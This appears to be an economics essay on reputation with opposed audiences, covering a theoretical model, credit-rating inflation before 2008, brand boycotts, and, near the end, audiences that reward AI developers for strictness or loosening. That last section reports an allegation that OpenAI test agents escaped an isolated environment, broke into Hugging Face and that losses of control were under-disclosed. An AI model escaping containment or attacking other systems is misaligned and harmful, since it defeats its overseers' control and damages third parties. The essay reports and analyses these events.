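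An example from the draft shows how this can happen. A firm sells one product to two buyers. One would like it to be at 1 on some scale of taste, and the other would like it to be at −1. Say that each will pay 3 minus the square of the distance between their ideal and where they think the product is, and that the firm must charge both the same price. (The draft also subtracts something for uncertainty. Its formula for selling to both seems to contain a slip, which these figures correct.)

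| Where buyers think the product is | Best revenue | Who buys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | Both |
| 0.3 | 2.62 | Both |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | One |
| 1 | 3.00 | One |

A reputation in the exact middle is worth most, but one slightly to the side is worth less than one at the extreme. A firm at 0.2 would like to move back to the middle, while one at 0.5 would like to specialise further. If the most a buyer would pay were 1.5, the middle would no longer be best, because the firm would earn 1 there and 1.5 at either extreme.

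Bar-Isaac and Deb connect such reversals to the history of Marlboro cigarettes. Philip Morris first marketed Marlboro to women as "Mild as May", then in the 1950s turned the brand into a symbol of masculinity. The case illustrates a reversal, but it is weak evidence for the model because a company can rebrand a product for many other reasons.

Competition can make a middling reputation the least profitable one. In another of the draft's examples, buyers differ in how much they care about quality, and a new firm faces a rival whose quality everyone knows. If buyers think the new firm is exactly as good as the rival, price competition leaves it with no profit. It makes a profit if buyers think it is clearly better, or if they think it is somewhat worse and it charges less.

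### A known last period

Compromise disappears if the manager's job has a known end. In the last period she does her own kind of project whatever the directors believe, and they pay a total of 2λ + 2(1 − λ) = 2. Her reputation does not affect that total, so she would not give up 0.6 in the period before to keep them uncertain. According to Bar-Isaac and Deb, the same reasoning rules out compromise with any known number of periods.

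If the directors have even a small suspicion that the manager is someone who always does mixed projects, she may imitate that type for some time, even though everyone knows when her job will end. A small doubt had a similar effect in Kreps and Wilson's model of a monopolist.

Doubt about the manager's type can also stay valuable to her until the end if she needs both directors at once, perhaps because either could veto her promotion. The 2012 draft models this with a bonus of γ times the square root of the product of the two payments. Suppose γ = 1 and λ = 0.5. In the last period, a manager whose type is unknown receives 1 from each director and a bonus of 1, for a total of 3, while a manager whose type is known receives 2 and no bonus. The difference of 1 is worth 0.9 one period earlier, which is more than the 0.6 she gives up on two mixed projects. At λ = 0.95, however, the bonus is worth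 only about 0.39 one period earlier, and she stops compromising.

With a bonus of this kind, compromise may no longer benefit the manager. Her decision depends only on what she gives up by hiding her type, so she might do mixed projects even if neither director valued them much. If m were 0.2 and λ were 0.5, she would earn 0.6 in the first period by compromising as expected, but she would have earned 3 if everyone had expected her to do her own kind of project. The claim that reputation never hurts under common observation therefore depends on the assumption that she simply adds up the two payments.

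### Costs for which the model makes no prediction

In this example, under separate observation, catering to both directors requires C to be at most 0.9, and full separation requires C to be at least 18. Between these values, the model has no pure-strategy Markov equilibrium.

A cost of 2 shows why, because whatever the directors expected would turn out to be wrong. If they expected full separation, a finance type would pay 2 once to fool the marketing director and gain 2 in every later period. If they expected catering, she would spend her entire income of 2 on the act, so she would do better to stop and receive only the finance director's 1.

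In one other pattern, both types cater to one director and each does its own kind of project for the other. But this requires δ to be below 1/2, so it can't supply the missing equilibrium for a patient manager. Bar-Isaac and Deb acknowledge that equilibria of the kind they study may not exist. They say that others do exist if the manager can randomise and her choices can depend on more than beliefs, but they don't work out what happens in them. For a patient manager, the paper therefore demonstrates harm only when catering is fairly cheap. When C is 18 or more, the manager earns 2, the same as without a reputation.

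The figure of 18 also depends on the assumption that a director never changes his mind once he is certain. After seeing one marketing project, the marketing director keeps paying 2 even if he sees only finance projects from then on. If he changed his mind as soon as the marketing projects stopped, each one would cost C and bring in 2 one period later. Full separation would then hold whenever C was at least 1.8. The 2012 draft gives the same threshold, 2δ, for a manager who works for two periods. The gap would remain, but it would run from 0.9 to 1.8.

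### Audiences that pay only for what they receive

The most important assumption may be that both directors care about both projects. Bar-Isaac and Deb say this fits shareholders, who have a financial interest in everything a chief executive does, including dealings with the unions. It doesn't fit a shopper who cares only about the product they are buying.

Bar-Isaac and Deb find that catering can persist under common observation when each audience pays only for its own part, because pleasing one audience then no longer means giving the other something worse.

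Without a reputation, the manager now earns λ + (1 − λ) = 1. If she caters, each director gets the project he wants and pays 1 for it, so she earns 1.5 after paying 0.5 for the project that doesn't suit her. A finance type who stopped catering would lose the marketing director's payment and be left with 1. She therefore keeps catering if C ≤ δ, even when both directors can see everything.

Separate observation does no harm in this case, because neither director cares about the project he can't see. She caters and earns 1.5 under either arrangement, which is more than she would earn without a reputation. Compromise is still impossible under separate observation, and under common observation it would earn her 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, so she would gain nothing from it.

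So opposed tastes and separate observation are not enough to make reputation harmful. Each audience must also care about conduct that it cannot see.

### When one audience matters more

In the main model, the directors matter equally to the manager. The 2012 draft allows one director to matter less, and shows that compromise cannot arise if that director doesn't matter at all.

The same formulas show how nearly equal they have to be. Let the finance director's payments be worth a fraction α of the marketing director's. A marketing type can always earn 2 by revealing herself, so she will compromise only if

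c ≤ δ((1 + α)m − 1).

With the numbers used here, α must be at least 2/3. Below that, the marketing type would rather serve the marketing director openly than keep her colleague's support. The sender in Goltsman and Pavlov's model and the adviser in Morris's model with two suspicious audiences also stop being honest when one audience matters much more than the other.

### Later work on the middle ground

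In Bar-Isaac and Deb's model, the manager never overdoes a compromise, because there is only one kind of mixed project. In *Horizontal Reputation and Strategic Audience Management*, Bouvard and Levy (2020) study a decision maker who does best with a particular intermediate reputation, the one at which the average member of the audience would fully trust the decision maker's aims. They find two equilibria in which the decision maker moves towards that reputation, moderately in one and too far in the other. In the second, the result can be worse than if reputation played no part. For instance, a politician who seems too far to the left might adopt policies too far to the right to correct the impression.

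This qualifies the favourable result for when all audiences see the same thing. A decision maker can have a good reason to seek an intermediate reputation and still do harm while building it. Bouvard and Levy suggest that delegating some decisions to people with different aims, or centralizing decisions, can reduce the harm.

The results are less encouraging when decision makers choose their own audiences. *Horizontal Reputation*, an earlier version of Bouvard and Levy's paper, finds that they choose audiences that are too narrow and agree with them too much, which makes the overreaction worse. In Bar-Isaac and Deb's model, a manager can gain by dropping a director, but others do not necessarily gain when firms choose whom to answer to.

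Bouvard and Lévy (2018), in *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets*, show that a company that certifies products may earn the most with an intermediate reputation for accuracy, because greater accuracy attracts sellers of good products but can put off sellers of bad ones. The certifier may then make its certificates less informative to protect its profit, which leaves the market as a whole worse off.

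Some field evidence suggests that the same person can have different reputations with different audiences. *The Art of Representation* (Ertug, Yogev and colleagues, 2016) used data on emerging contemporary artists and found that distinguishing between these reputations helped explain the artists' success with each audience. However, an artist's success does not show whether they made different work for each audience, or whether either audience trusted them less because of it.

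## Evidence from credit ratings and consumer boycotts

Credit rating agencies serve two audiences that want opposite things. Investors use ratings to judge how likely a borrower is to default, so they want strict ones. Bond issuers want high ratings, which let them borrow more cheaply, and they also pay the agencies. Investors paid until the early 1970s, but photocopiers made it easy to share ratings without paying, which is partly why the agencies began charging issuers instead. Rating a $200 million bond costs the issuer roughly $80,000 to $100,000 (Jeon and Lovo, 2013, *Credit rating industry*).

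A former executive of Moody's, one of the three largest rating agencies, said that the firm's track record was its "bread and butter". Another said that the firm had worked systematically to replace a culture of getting ratings right with a "business-friendly" one. Bouvard and Lévy quote both as evidence that an agency wants to be known both for accuracy and for being business-friendly.

### A public reputation and a private one

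In *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation* (Frenkel, 2015), a rating agency tries to look credible to investors and lenient to issuers. Both audiences see the same rating, which differs slightly from the separate observation in Bar-Isaac and Deb's model, but issuers know more about the security than investors do. An issuer that receives a top grade for bonds it knows are poor learns something about how lenient the agency is. Investors see only the grade, which good bonds would also have received.

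A hypothetical example illustrates the difference. Suppose 70% of securities are good and everyone thinks an agency is equally likely to be strict or lenient. Both kinds of agency give good securities the top grade. A strict one also gives it to 10% of bad securities by mistake, and a lenient one gives it to 80% of them. An issuer that knows its security is bad and sees it get the top grade thinks the agency is lenient with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. Investors who see the same grade put the probability at only 56%. If the security then defaults, as 5% of good ones and 30% of bad ones do, investors raise their estimate to 71%, still well below the issuer's.

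An agency that inflates a rating can therefore win over the issuer while losing less trust among investors. But this is worthwhile only if the issuer comes back with enough business. Suppose each inflated rating loses the agency 2 through reduced investor trust, and the agency would gain 50 in future business if every issuer knew it was lenient. Convincing one issuer is worth 10 if there are five of equal size, but only 0.5 if there are a hundred, in which case the agency does better to stay strict. This assumes issuers don't share what they learn about the agency. Frenkel argues that this is why inflation appeared in the markets for mortgage securities and similar products, which had few issuers.

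Models in which rating agencies simply seek fees leave out differences in what issuers and investors know about an agency. In *Credit Rating and Competition* (Camanho, Deb and Liu, 2010), an agency inflates a rating to collect today's fee and risks losing business later if the project fails. A new issuer arrives in every period, so issuers and investors always hold the same belief about the agency. Camanho and colleagues note that returning issuers would know more than investors, and the agency in Frenkel's model exploits this difference.

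### When a certifier can be too accurate

Bouvard and Lévy reach a similar conclusion without any private reputation. In their model, a seller knows whether its product is good or bad. Buyers value a good product at 1 and a bad one at 0, and buy only certified products. The certifier passes every good product and a share q of the bad ones. The seller pays φ to apply, whether or not the product passes, and the certifier earns more when more sellers apply.

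Bad sellers apply until their expected revenue only just covers the cost. If P is the price of a certified product, this means

q × P = φ, or P = φ/q.

A good seller applies if P − φ is more than the product is worth to them. Greater accuracy lowers q, which raises the price but makes bad sellers more likely to fail. The table applies the model to 40 good sellers and 60 bad ones, with φ = 0.2 and good sellers' own valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1.

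| Share of bad products caught | Price of a certified product | Good sellers who apply | Bad sellers who apply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 2 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| 71% | 0.70 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 78% | 0.91 | 28 | 13 | 41 |

The certifier earns most when it catches about 71% of bad products. Catching 78% would let more good sellers trade, which is the only source of social benefit, but would deter more than half of the bad sellers. A certifier that seems to catch fewer than 71% therefore tries harder, while one that seems to catch more will pay to make its tests worse.

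The effect of a rival certifier depends on whether sellers can use both. If they can use only one, good sellers choose the more accurate one, bad sellers follow them, and a certifier has less reason to lower its standards. If they can use both, each certifier adds to the scrutiny of bad sellers, so each prefers to be less accurate than it would be alone. Bond markets look more like the second case, because issuers often buy several ratings.

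In this model everyone holds the same belief about the certifier, so the certifier is tempted to be lenient even when there are thousands of small sellers. In Frenkel's model, the rating agency is tempted only when there are a few large sellers. Researchers could therefore compare the models by checking whether certifiers are lenient in markets with many small sellers.

### How mortgage securities got their grades

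Before 2008, many mortgage loans ended up in collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of debt divided into slices called tranches that take losses in a fixed order. The safest tranches usually received AAA, the highest grade. Jeon and Lovo report that about 60% of all such structured products had an AAA rating, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds. When house prices fell, the rating agencies lowered many of these ratings. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, count more than 11,000 downgrades of securities that had been rated AAA.

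The rating agencies' models were weak, but this doesn't fully explain their ratings, because one large agency did not keep to its own model. In 2007, the model used by Fitch, the third-largest agency, assumed that house prices would keep rising, and a fall of 2% would have been enough to break it. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the large agency's model results with its ratings of 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. On average, the share of a CDO rated AAA was 12.1 percentage points larger than the model justified, and 84% of the adjustments were upwards.

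The adjustments were largest where the model was least favourable. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results, the model justified an AAA rating for 42.6% of the CDO, but the agency rated 69.4% AAA. In the fifth with the highest results, the agency made almost no adjustment. Neither the manager's experience nor features such as insurance explained the pattern. CDOs with larger adjustments later had more downgrades, which is evidence against the idea that analysts were correcting the model with better information.

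Griffin and Tang also found that almost none of the AAA tranches issued before April 2007 met the agency's published limit on default risk for that grade. They estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its limits, the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB, near the bottom of investment grade. The 916 CDOs would then have been worth about $86 billion less.

A second comparison is between two departments of the same agency. The ratings division rated new CDOs for issuers who might take their business elsewhere, while the surveillance department monitored CDOs after they had been sold. Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, found that the ratings division made more favourable assumptions about CDOs than the surveillance department did, and that CDOs with the more favourable assumptions were more likely to be downgraded.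 A general lack of expertise cannot easily explain the difference, since both departments belonged to the same agency.

### Shopping, fees or a double reputation

Published ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. An issuer may ask several agencies for a rating and publish only the best, which economists call rating shopping. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2017), in *The Economics of Credit Rating Agencies*, distinguish this from inflation by the agencies themselves. With pure shopping, each agency's judgement is unbiased, and the bias comes from which ratings the issuer publishes. A security with two top ratings should then be safer than a security with only one, because two unbiased agencies have rated it highly.

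*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) covers 2,790 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). Investors accepted lower returns on AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's than on those rated by only one of the two, but the tranches with both ratings later performed worse.

The reason may be that each agency was watching the other. For 716 of the CDOs, Griffin and colleagues had both agencies' assumptions, which often differed widely. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P added about 7% to its own model's result. When S&P's assumptions about the underlying debts allowed 10% more than Moody's did, Moody's added about 3.5%. These adjustments predicted later downgrades too. A former Moody's manager told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that he had managed to turn down only one CDO, and that the bank then got its two AAA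 ratings by going to another agency.

Benmelech and Dlugosz, by contrast, found that tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded, as the shopping account predicts. Their data end in January 2008, before many of the downgrades, so their result may reflect only the first tranches to fail. More than 80% of the tranches had two or three ratings, which limits how much of the collapse ratings shopping could explain.

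| Explanation | What it predicts | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Rating shopping | Agencies keep to their standards, and two ratings are safer than one | Agencies went beyond their models; AAA tranches with two ratings did worse in the larger sample |
| Weak models | Ratings follow the models | AAA shares averaged 12.1 points above one agency's model |
| Seeking today's fee | Agencies give way when a client could leave | Agencies moved towards a more lenient rival |
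| Double reputation | Large, returning issuers get the most lenient ratings | Large issuers got better ratings, and their securities did worse |

The last finding comes from work on mortgage securities by Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan, which Griffin and colleagues cite. Jeon and Lovo cite a study by Harald Hau and two co-authors as support for Frenkel. It found that agencies gave better ratings to large banks and to those likely to hire them to rate more securities.

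Evidence that rating agencies favour large banks supports Frenkel's model but does not prove it. Large banks also pay more in fees, so an agency concerned only with immediate revenue would favour them too. Frenkel's model requires the bank to learn from a generous rating that the agency is lenient, and to return for that reason. A sharper test would be whether issuers were more likely to return after an undeserved AAA than after a deserved one.

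The two explanations call for different remedies. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the three largest rating agencies to agree to charge their fees upfront, whatever the rating. That reduces the temptation to inflate a rating to earn the fee on the same deal, but an agency could still be lenient to win the next one. Jeon and Lovo suggest making issuers change agencies regularly or having a public board assign agencies, either of which would mean that a reputation for leniency brought in little business.

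### What a new competitor changed

Corporate bonds offer a useful comparison because thousands of companies issue them, so a rating agency gains little from a private reputation with any one company. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied this market between 1995 and 2006, when Fitch was growing into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare ratings from Moody's and S&P under different levels of competition.

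The older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch's market share was larger. An increase of about 14 percentage points in that share was associated with an average rise of 0.19 steps on the rating scale, equivalent to about one company in five moving up a step. The effect on individual bonds was smaller, equivalent to about one bond in 17 moving up a step.

The ratings also became less informative. In one version of the analysis, companies with a speculative ("junk") rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with an investment-grade rating in industries where Fitch had a small share, but only 2.2 times as likely where it had a large share. Issuers shopping for favorable ratings can't easily explain the results, because Moody's and S&P rate practically all American corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays.

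Becker and Milbourn favor the explanation that competition reduced the future profits that a good reputation protects. In Mailath's example, a competitor that halved the later loss from cheating would raise the discount factor needed for honesty from 1/2 to 2/3. Bouvard and Lévy's model of sellers who use two certifiers also fits the results. Frenkel's mechanism probably contributes less here.

These results may not be causal. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined them and attributed the pattern to differences between industries rather than to competition from Fitch. New competitors are also not always lenient. According to Jeon and Lovo, when S&P began rating insurance companies, it used stricter standards than the agency that had held a monopoly.

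### Brands with politically divided customers

An issuer can reward a lenient rating agency with a large contract, while a shopper can only buy a little more or a little less, so shoppers affect a company only when many of them act.

In July 2020, the chief executive of Goya, an American company known for Latin American foods, praised President Trump at the White House. Trump's opponents called for a boycott, and his supporters urged people to buy more. In *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (2023), Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu used household purchase records to measure the effect on sales. Calls for a boycott dominated social media and the news, but Goya's sales rose by about 22%. The increase disappeared within three weeks. Much of it came from first-time buyers in heavily Republican areas, and sales in heavily Democratic areas did not fall by a similar amount.

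The beer brand Bud Light, by contrast, suffered lasting damage after conservatives boycotted it in April 2023 over a promotion with the transgender influencer Dylan Mulvaney. In *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (2024), the same three researchers report that its sales over the next three months were about 28% lower than in the same months of earlier years. The brewer's American revenue, which covers all its brands, fell by about 10% in the second quarter of 2023, a drop the company blamed mainly on Bud Light. In the first quarter of 2024, that revenue was still about 9% lower than a year earlier, before the boycott began.

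Supportive buying outweighed the boycott of Goya, but the boycott of Bud Light far outweighed any supportive buying. One likely reason is that the two brands had different existing customers. Bud Light had many conservative drinkers, who could switch to a similar beer on the same shelf. Goya had few regular customers in heavily Republican areas, so it could gain many new buyers there. Many of its existing customers may also have found its products harder to replace.

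In *Should Your Brand Pick a Side?* (2020), Chris Hydock, Neeru Paharia and Sean Blair find that disagreement with a brand's political stance repels an individual more than agreement attracts one. A small brand can still gain from taking a stance, because it has few customers to lose and many to win.

Suppose that half of all consumers like a brand's stance and half dislike it. The stance drives away 20% of the customers who dislike it and attracts 5% of the non-customers who like it. A brand with 40% of the market loses 4 percentage points of market share and gains 1.5, while a brand with 5% loses 0.5 and gains about 2.4.

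Bud Light's owner responded to the boycott by saying it had never meant to take part in a divisive discussion, but this move to the middle did not rescue the brand. The Human Rights Campaign, a gay and transgender rights group, then suspended the company's score in its index of employers, and some gay bars stopped selling the company's beer. Neither audience seems to have valued the retreat enough for the kind of compromise in Bar-Isaac and Deb's model to work.

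### Payment and memory

The models require estimates of how much each audience pays and how long it remembers. For rating agencies, both factors favoured the issuers. An issuer pays the agency directly and knows at once whether it got a generous rating. Investors affect the agency's income only indirectly, because a rating they distrust should be worth less to issuers. They also learn slowly whether ratings were accurate, since many corporate bonds mature ten or twenty years after agencies first rate them.

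Regulation weakened the investors' influence further. Many institutions could hold only bonds with a good enough rating, so issuers needed ratings even if nobody believed them. Jeon and Lovo note that the largest agencies remained very powerful after the crisis ruined their reputations. Investors presumably remembered the crisis, but many could not act on what they knew.

For consumer brands, how long a reaction lasts can matter more than its initial size. Even if Goya's sales had stayed 22% higher for the full three weeks, the gain would have equaled about two thirds of one week's normal sales. Bud Light lost 28% of its sales over three months, or more than three and a half weeks' normal sales, and the losses continued after that. Although the percentages are similar, Bud Light's loss was at least five times as large as Goya's gain, relative to each brand's normal sales.

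The same calculation works for any audience whose reaction fades at a steady rate. If it first costs the firm L per period, and a share r of the effect survives from each period to the next, the total cost is

L/(1 − δr).

Suppose two audiences each cut their spending by 20 in the first month, and the monthly discount factor δ is 0.99. If half of the first audience's cut persists from each month to the next, it costs the firm a discounted total of about 40. If nine tenths of the second audience's cut persists, it costs about 183. A firm that offended the second audience to please the first would lose heavily, even though the two initial cuts were equal.

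## Which audiences reward AI developers for strictness and which for loosening

A rating agency has two main audiences, issuers and investors, and researchers know roughly how each rewards it. AI developers have more audiences, many of which want strictness in some matters and loosening in others. Loosening here means weakening a restriction, safeguard or safety commitment. Models of opposed preferences apply only to the extent that the audiences disagree, and their predictions depend on how much each audience rewards the developer.

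| Audience | Rewards strictness when | Rewards loosening when | How it pays or punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | A model could harm them | A model refuses a harmless request | Subscriptions, switching, lawsuits |
| Business customers | They would bear the cost of a failure | A restriction blocks their work | Contracts |
| Governments as buyers | They need secure products | The developer forbids a use they want | Contracts, exclusion |
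| Governments as regulators | The public bears the danger | They want faster development | Laws, fines, court orders |
| Investors | An accident could destroy future profits | Caution delays sales | Share price |
| Staff | They fear what they are building | Rules slow their research | Joining, resigning, speaking out |
| Voters | They fear harm | They want the benefits sooner | Elected officials |

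Courts decide which of the other audiences' punishments stand. They are not in the table because they don't buy, invest or vote. In two disputes that reached American courts in 2026, public bodies punished developers for opposite conduct.

### A buyer that punished restrictions

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the two sides later failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States.

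The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which kept Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work for it. Because the Pentagon relied on two laws, Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts.

Anthropic won the first case in August 2026, when a federal judge in California found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The judge also barred the government from enforcing rules meant to cut Anthropic off from federal work. The government had punished the company for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

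Anthropic lost the second case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), on September 25, when the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case lets an agency exclude a supplier if there is a risk that someone could sabotage or manipulate its product. The head of the agency must also find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had ample support for its decision.

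Katsas's reasons were about reputation in the economist's sense. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation already under way overseas. This left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform "as needed and intended". The Pentagon wanted looser conduct, and it stopped buying because the strictness it had seen led it to expect more.

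The two judges also disagreed about why the Pentagon punished Anthropic. The August judge ruled that it was for criticizing the government. Katsas held that it was for refusing to accept an essential contract term, not for supporting more AI regulation. If the August judge is right, a developer can lose business by talking about safety as well as by acting on it, which gives it a reason to keep quiet.

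On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch.

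### How much the Pentagon's custom was worth

The Pentagon contract was small for Anthropic. The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), cites an analyst's figure of $81 billion for the company's annualised revenue at the end of October 2026. Even if the Pentagon had paid all $200 million in one year, it would have been about 0.25% of that.

The effect on other customers could be larger. Contractors may find it simpler to stop using Claude altogether than to keep it out of their Pentagon work, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advise them to consider stopping. If contractors who account for 1% of Anthropic's revenue left, the company would lose $810 million a year, or four times the value of the contract. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands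 the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

The appeals court received fifteen outside briefs supporting Anthropic and one supporting the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included retired military officers, former judges, civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians, investors, and employees of OpenAI and Google. But a brief costs little compared with a lost contract, and some of these groups may have cared more about limiting the government's power than about AI safety. The number of briefs is therefore weak evidence of how much business a developer could win by being strict.

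### A state that punished weak safeguards

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is in trouble for the opposite reason. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over a July attack by its AI agents, which are systems that can carry out tasks with limited human direction. During a cybersecurity test, hundreds of agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days.

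In the complaint *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack foreseeable. He alleges that OpenAI removed protections from its experimental models, tested them in an environment with known flaws, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

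Bonta also accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public by promising close monitoring and secure test environments. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

No court has ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit seems to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards since July and published technical and independent reports.

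In his suit against OpenAI, Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its business arm. The penalties would come to $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, but $5 billion if it instead counted every misled customer and found a million of them. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and he wants a court order to change how the company works. The order might matter more than the money if it slowed the company's research.

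Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of releasing a product that it knew could harm consumers. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) also mentions several suits claiming that ChatGPT contributed to delusions, suicides or violent crimes. Voters elect the attorney general in both states, and California's Bonta is a Democrat while Uthmeier is a Republican. This suggests that officials in both parties see some political benefit in holding AI developers to account, though two lawsuits are weak evidence of what voters want.

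### Opposite conduct in different matters

The Pentagon punished Anthropic for being too strict, while California is trying to punish OpenAI for not being strict enough, which could suggest that a developer cannot please everyone.

The Pentagon objected to limits on what a customer could do with a finished product, while California objected to poor control over experimental models. A developer could address both objections by letting the military use its model for any lawful purpose and testing its agents in a secure environment. Nothing in the Pentagon's case suggests that it would like agents to escape during tests, and a military buyer has obvious reasons to want them contained.

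Both complaints are about models not doing what someone wants. The Pentagon worried that Claude would not do what its users wanted, because its developer had trained it to refuse some tasks. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models don't do what OpenAI wants. Greater reliability would help with both complaints, except where the Pentagon and Claude's developer want different things.

The Pentagon acted on what it expected Anthropic to do next, as audiences do in models of reputation. California is seeking penalties for what OpenAI has already done, and it could collect them even if everyone believed the company had since become careful. Such penalties make loose conduct more expensive whatever their effect on reputation, so a firm that gains nothing by looking strict may still behave strictly to avoid them.

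### Customers and staff

Users and business customers provide most of a developer's income, but total revenue doesn't show what they think of its safeguards. The analyst cited by 金融界 expected Anthropic's annualised revenue to grow by about 10% in November, two months after the appeals court upheld its exclusion from Pentagon work. The company's restrictions have therefore not stopped it from growing quickly, but customers may be buying Claude because of them, in spite of them or without thinking about them.

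It would help to know how many customers leave after a refusal and how many leave after hearing about an accident. Those figures still wouldn't cleanly divide customers into those who favor strictness and those who favor loosening. A user who leaves because a model won't help with a crime novel is not asking for one that helps with crimes, and might sue if a chatbot encouraged a relative's delusions.

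Staff can penalise a developer by resigning or by criticising it in public. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months. Some argue that the company has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety, spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

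Anthropic seems too strict to the Pentagon, which objects to its limits on how others use Claude, and too loose to some of its former staff, who object to how fast it is making its models more powerful. Because the two groups are judging different things, a single reputation for being "strict" or "loose" cannot describe both opinions.

The departures are hard to value. A skilled researcher who leaves may take years of experience to a competitor, but other employees may prefer a company that moves faster, and people rarely say publicly why they stay.

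### The share price after a delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. He said it would use the time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions and values. He also said that no particular incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

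Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, Nolan reports, although investors might have been expected to dislike a delay. They finished the day up 15.86%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026), about 14 percentage points more than the Nasdaq index's 1.45% gain.

There are several reasons not to credit the delay with this:

- More than half of the rise came after the market opened, by which time the announcement was already public.
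- Rumours were circulating that Anthropic's revenue in November had beaten expectations, according to 金融界.
- Over the weekend, there had also been rumours that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption. These alarmed many people, but they may have persuaded some investors that its technology was ahead.
- The shares had gained 10.98% in the previous session, before the announcement, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) records. They had only been trading since November 19, and Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, describes a fall of more than 10% on the second day, when other AI stocks were falling too.

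The shares rise or fall by 10% so often that one day's move cannot show whether investors liked the delay, disliked it or ignored it. Later prices don't help much, because by the time the shares reached a new high on December 3, investors were also weighing news about cryptography, analysts' forecasts and the coming launch of futures on the stock.

Besides announcing a delay, Amodei called for mandatory testing by the government or licensed outsiders, and for rules to block models that exceed certain capability levels without matching safety improvements. Such rules would also bind Anthropic's competitors. Investors may have liked that, or the promise of better protection against theft, without valuing caution itself.

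The evidence counts against the claim that investors always punish a safety delay with an immediate and obvious fall in the share price. However, the price might have risen even more without the delay.

### When preferences conflict only in part

In the earlier illustration, looking strict is worth A − B, the difference between what the two audiences pay for opposite reputations. This assumes that every gain in one reputation is an equal loss in the other. The assumption fits a dispute over autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon wants Anthropic's restriction removed, but it doesn't fit a customer who wants both fewer needless refusals and fewer disasters.

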